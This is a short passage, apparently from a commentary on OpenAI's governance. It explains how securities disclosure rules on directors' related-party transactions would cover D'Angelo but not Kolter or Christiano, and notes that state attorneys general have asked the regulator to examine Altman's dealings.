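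Securities law may require more disclosure of those interests than AI law does. Ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to look into Altman's business dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public. A listed company must disclose transactions above $120,000 in which a director has a material interest. If OpenAI lists, that rule would cover D'Angelo as a director of OpenAI Group, but apparently not Kolter or Christiano, the two SSC members most independent of the business, because they sit only on the Foundation's board.
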